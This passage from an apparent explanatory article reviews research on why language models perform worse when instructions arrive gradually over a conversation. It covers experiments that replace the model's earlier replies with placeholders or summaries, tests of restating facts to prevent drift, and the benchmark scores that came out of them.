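| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradually | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradually, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Gradually, with all the pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The restatement at the end gives the model the same information as the single list, but scores were still 14 to 18 points lower. Something in the old conversation must account for the difference, possibly the wrong attempts, the extra text or both. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. Users should check that text first, since the model may include its own assumptions among the facts.

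In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly. They took finished conversations of the same kind, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with "Acknowledged" repeated to match the original length, so the shorter context does not explain the gain.

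However, removing the replies recovered only about 15% of what the models lost when they received instructions gradually. That loss averaged 0.19 across the five models, including 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.16 for Grok 4.5. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.13 on programming, where an earlier draft may be useful even if it is wrong. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15 overall. The model could also imitate the style of a history in which it only ever writes "Acknowledged".

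On tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Some of these changes probably happened by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated a selection of their edits, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Rerunning the original conversations would show how many outcomes change without any edit.

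Summaries may be a better compromise. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, answers were often as good as or better than those given with the full history, but they were much worse when the whole history, including the user's messages, was deleted. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and then for code that used another. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when its earlier code was in the context, but wrote correct code without that reply. About 36% of the users' later messages could be answered without any history, so only some follow-up questions test this kind of influence.

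In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and performance improved as they kept fewer. This works because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new number. An agent diagnosing a fault may need a result from much earlier, so it would have to retain facts selectively.

Stating a fact once may not be enough either. In Serval's runs with irrelevant text, stating the true count before every message prevented all counter errors over 200 steps, while errors still occurred in 19 of 20 runs with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error restored the count for at least five steps in only 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. The experimenter who supplied the reminders knew the right number, but an agent writing its own summary might not.

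To find the most harmful replies, Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one earlier reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of conversations. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and many had scored zero. Replacing an earlier reply helped slightly more than replacing a later one (the correlation with position was −0.14). Always deleting the first attempt would therefore miss many harmful replies and remove some useful ones.
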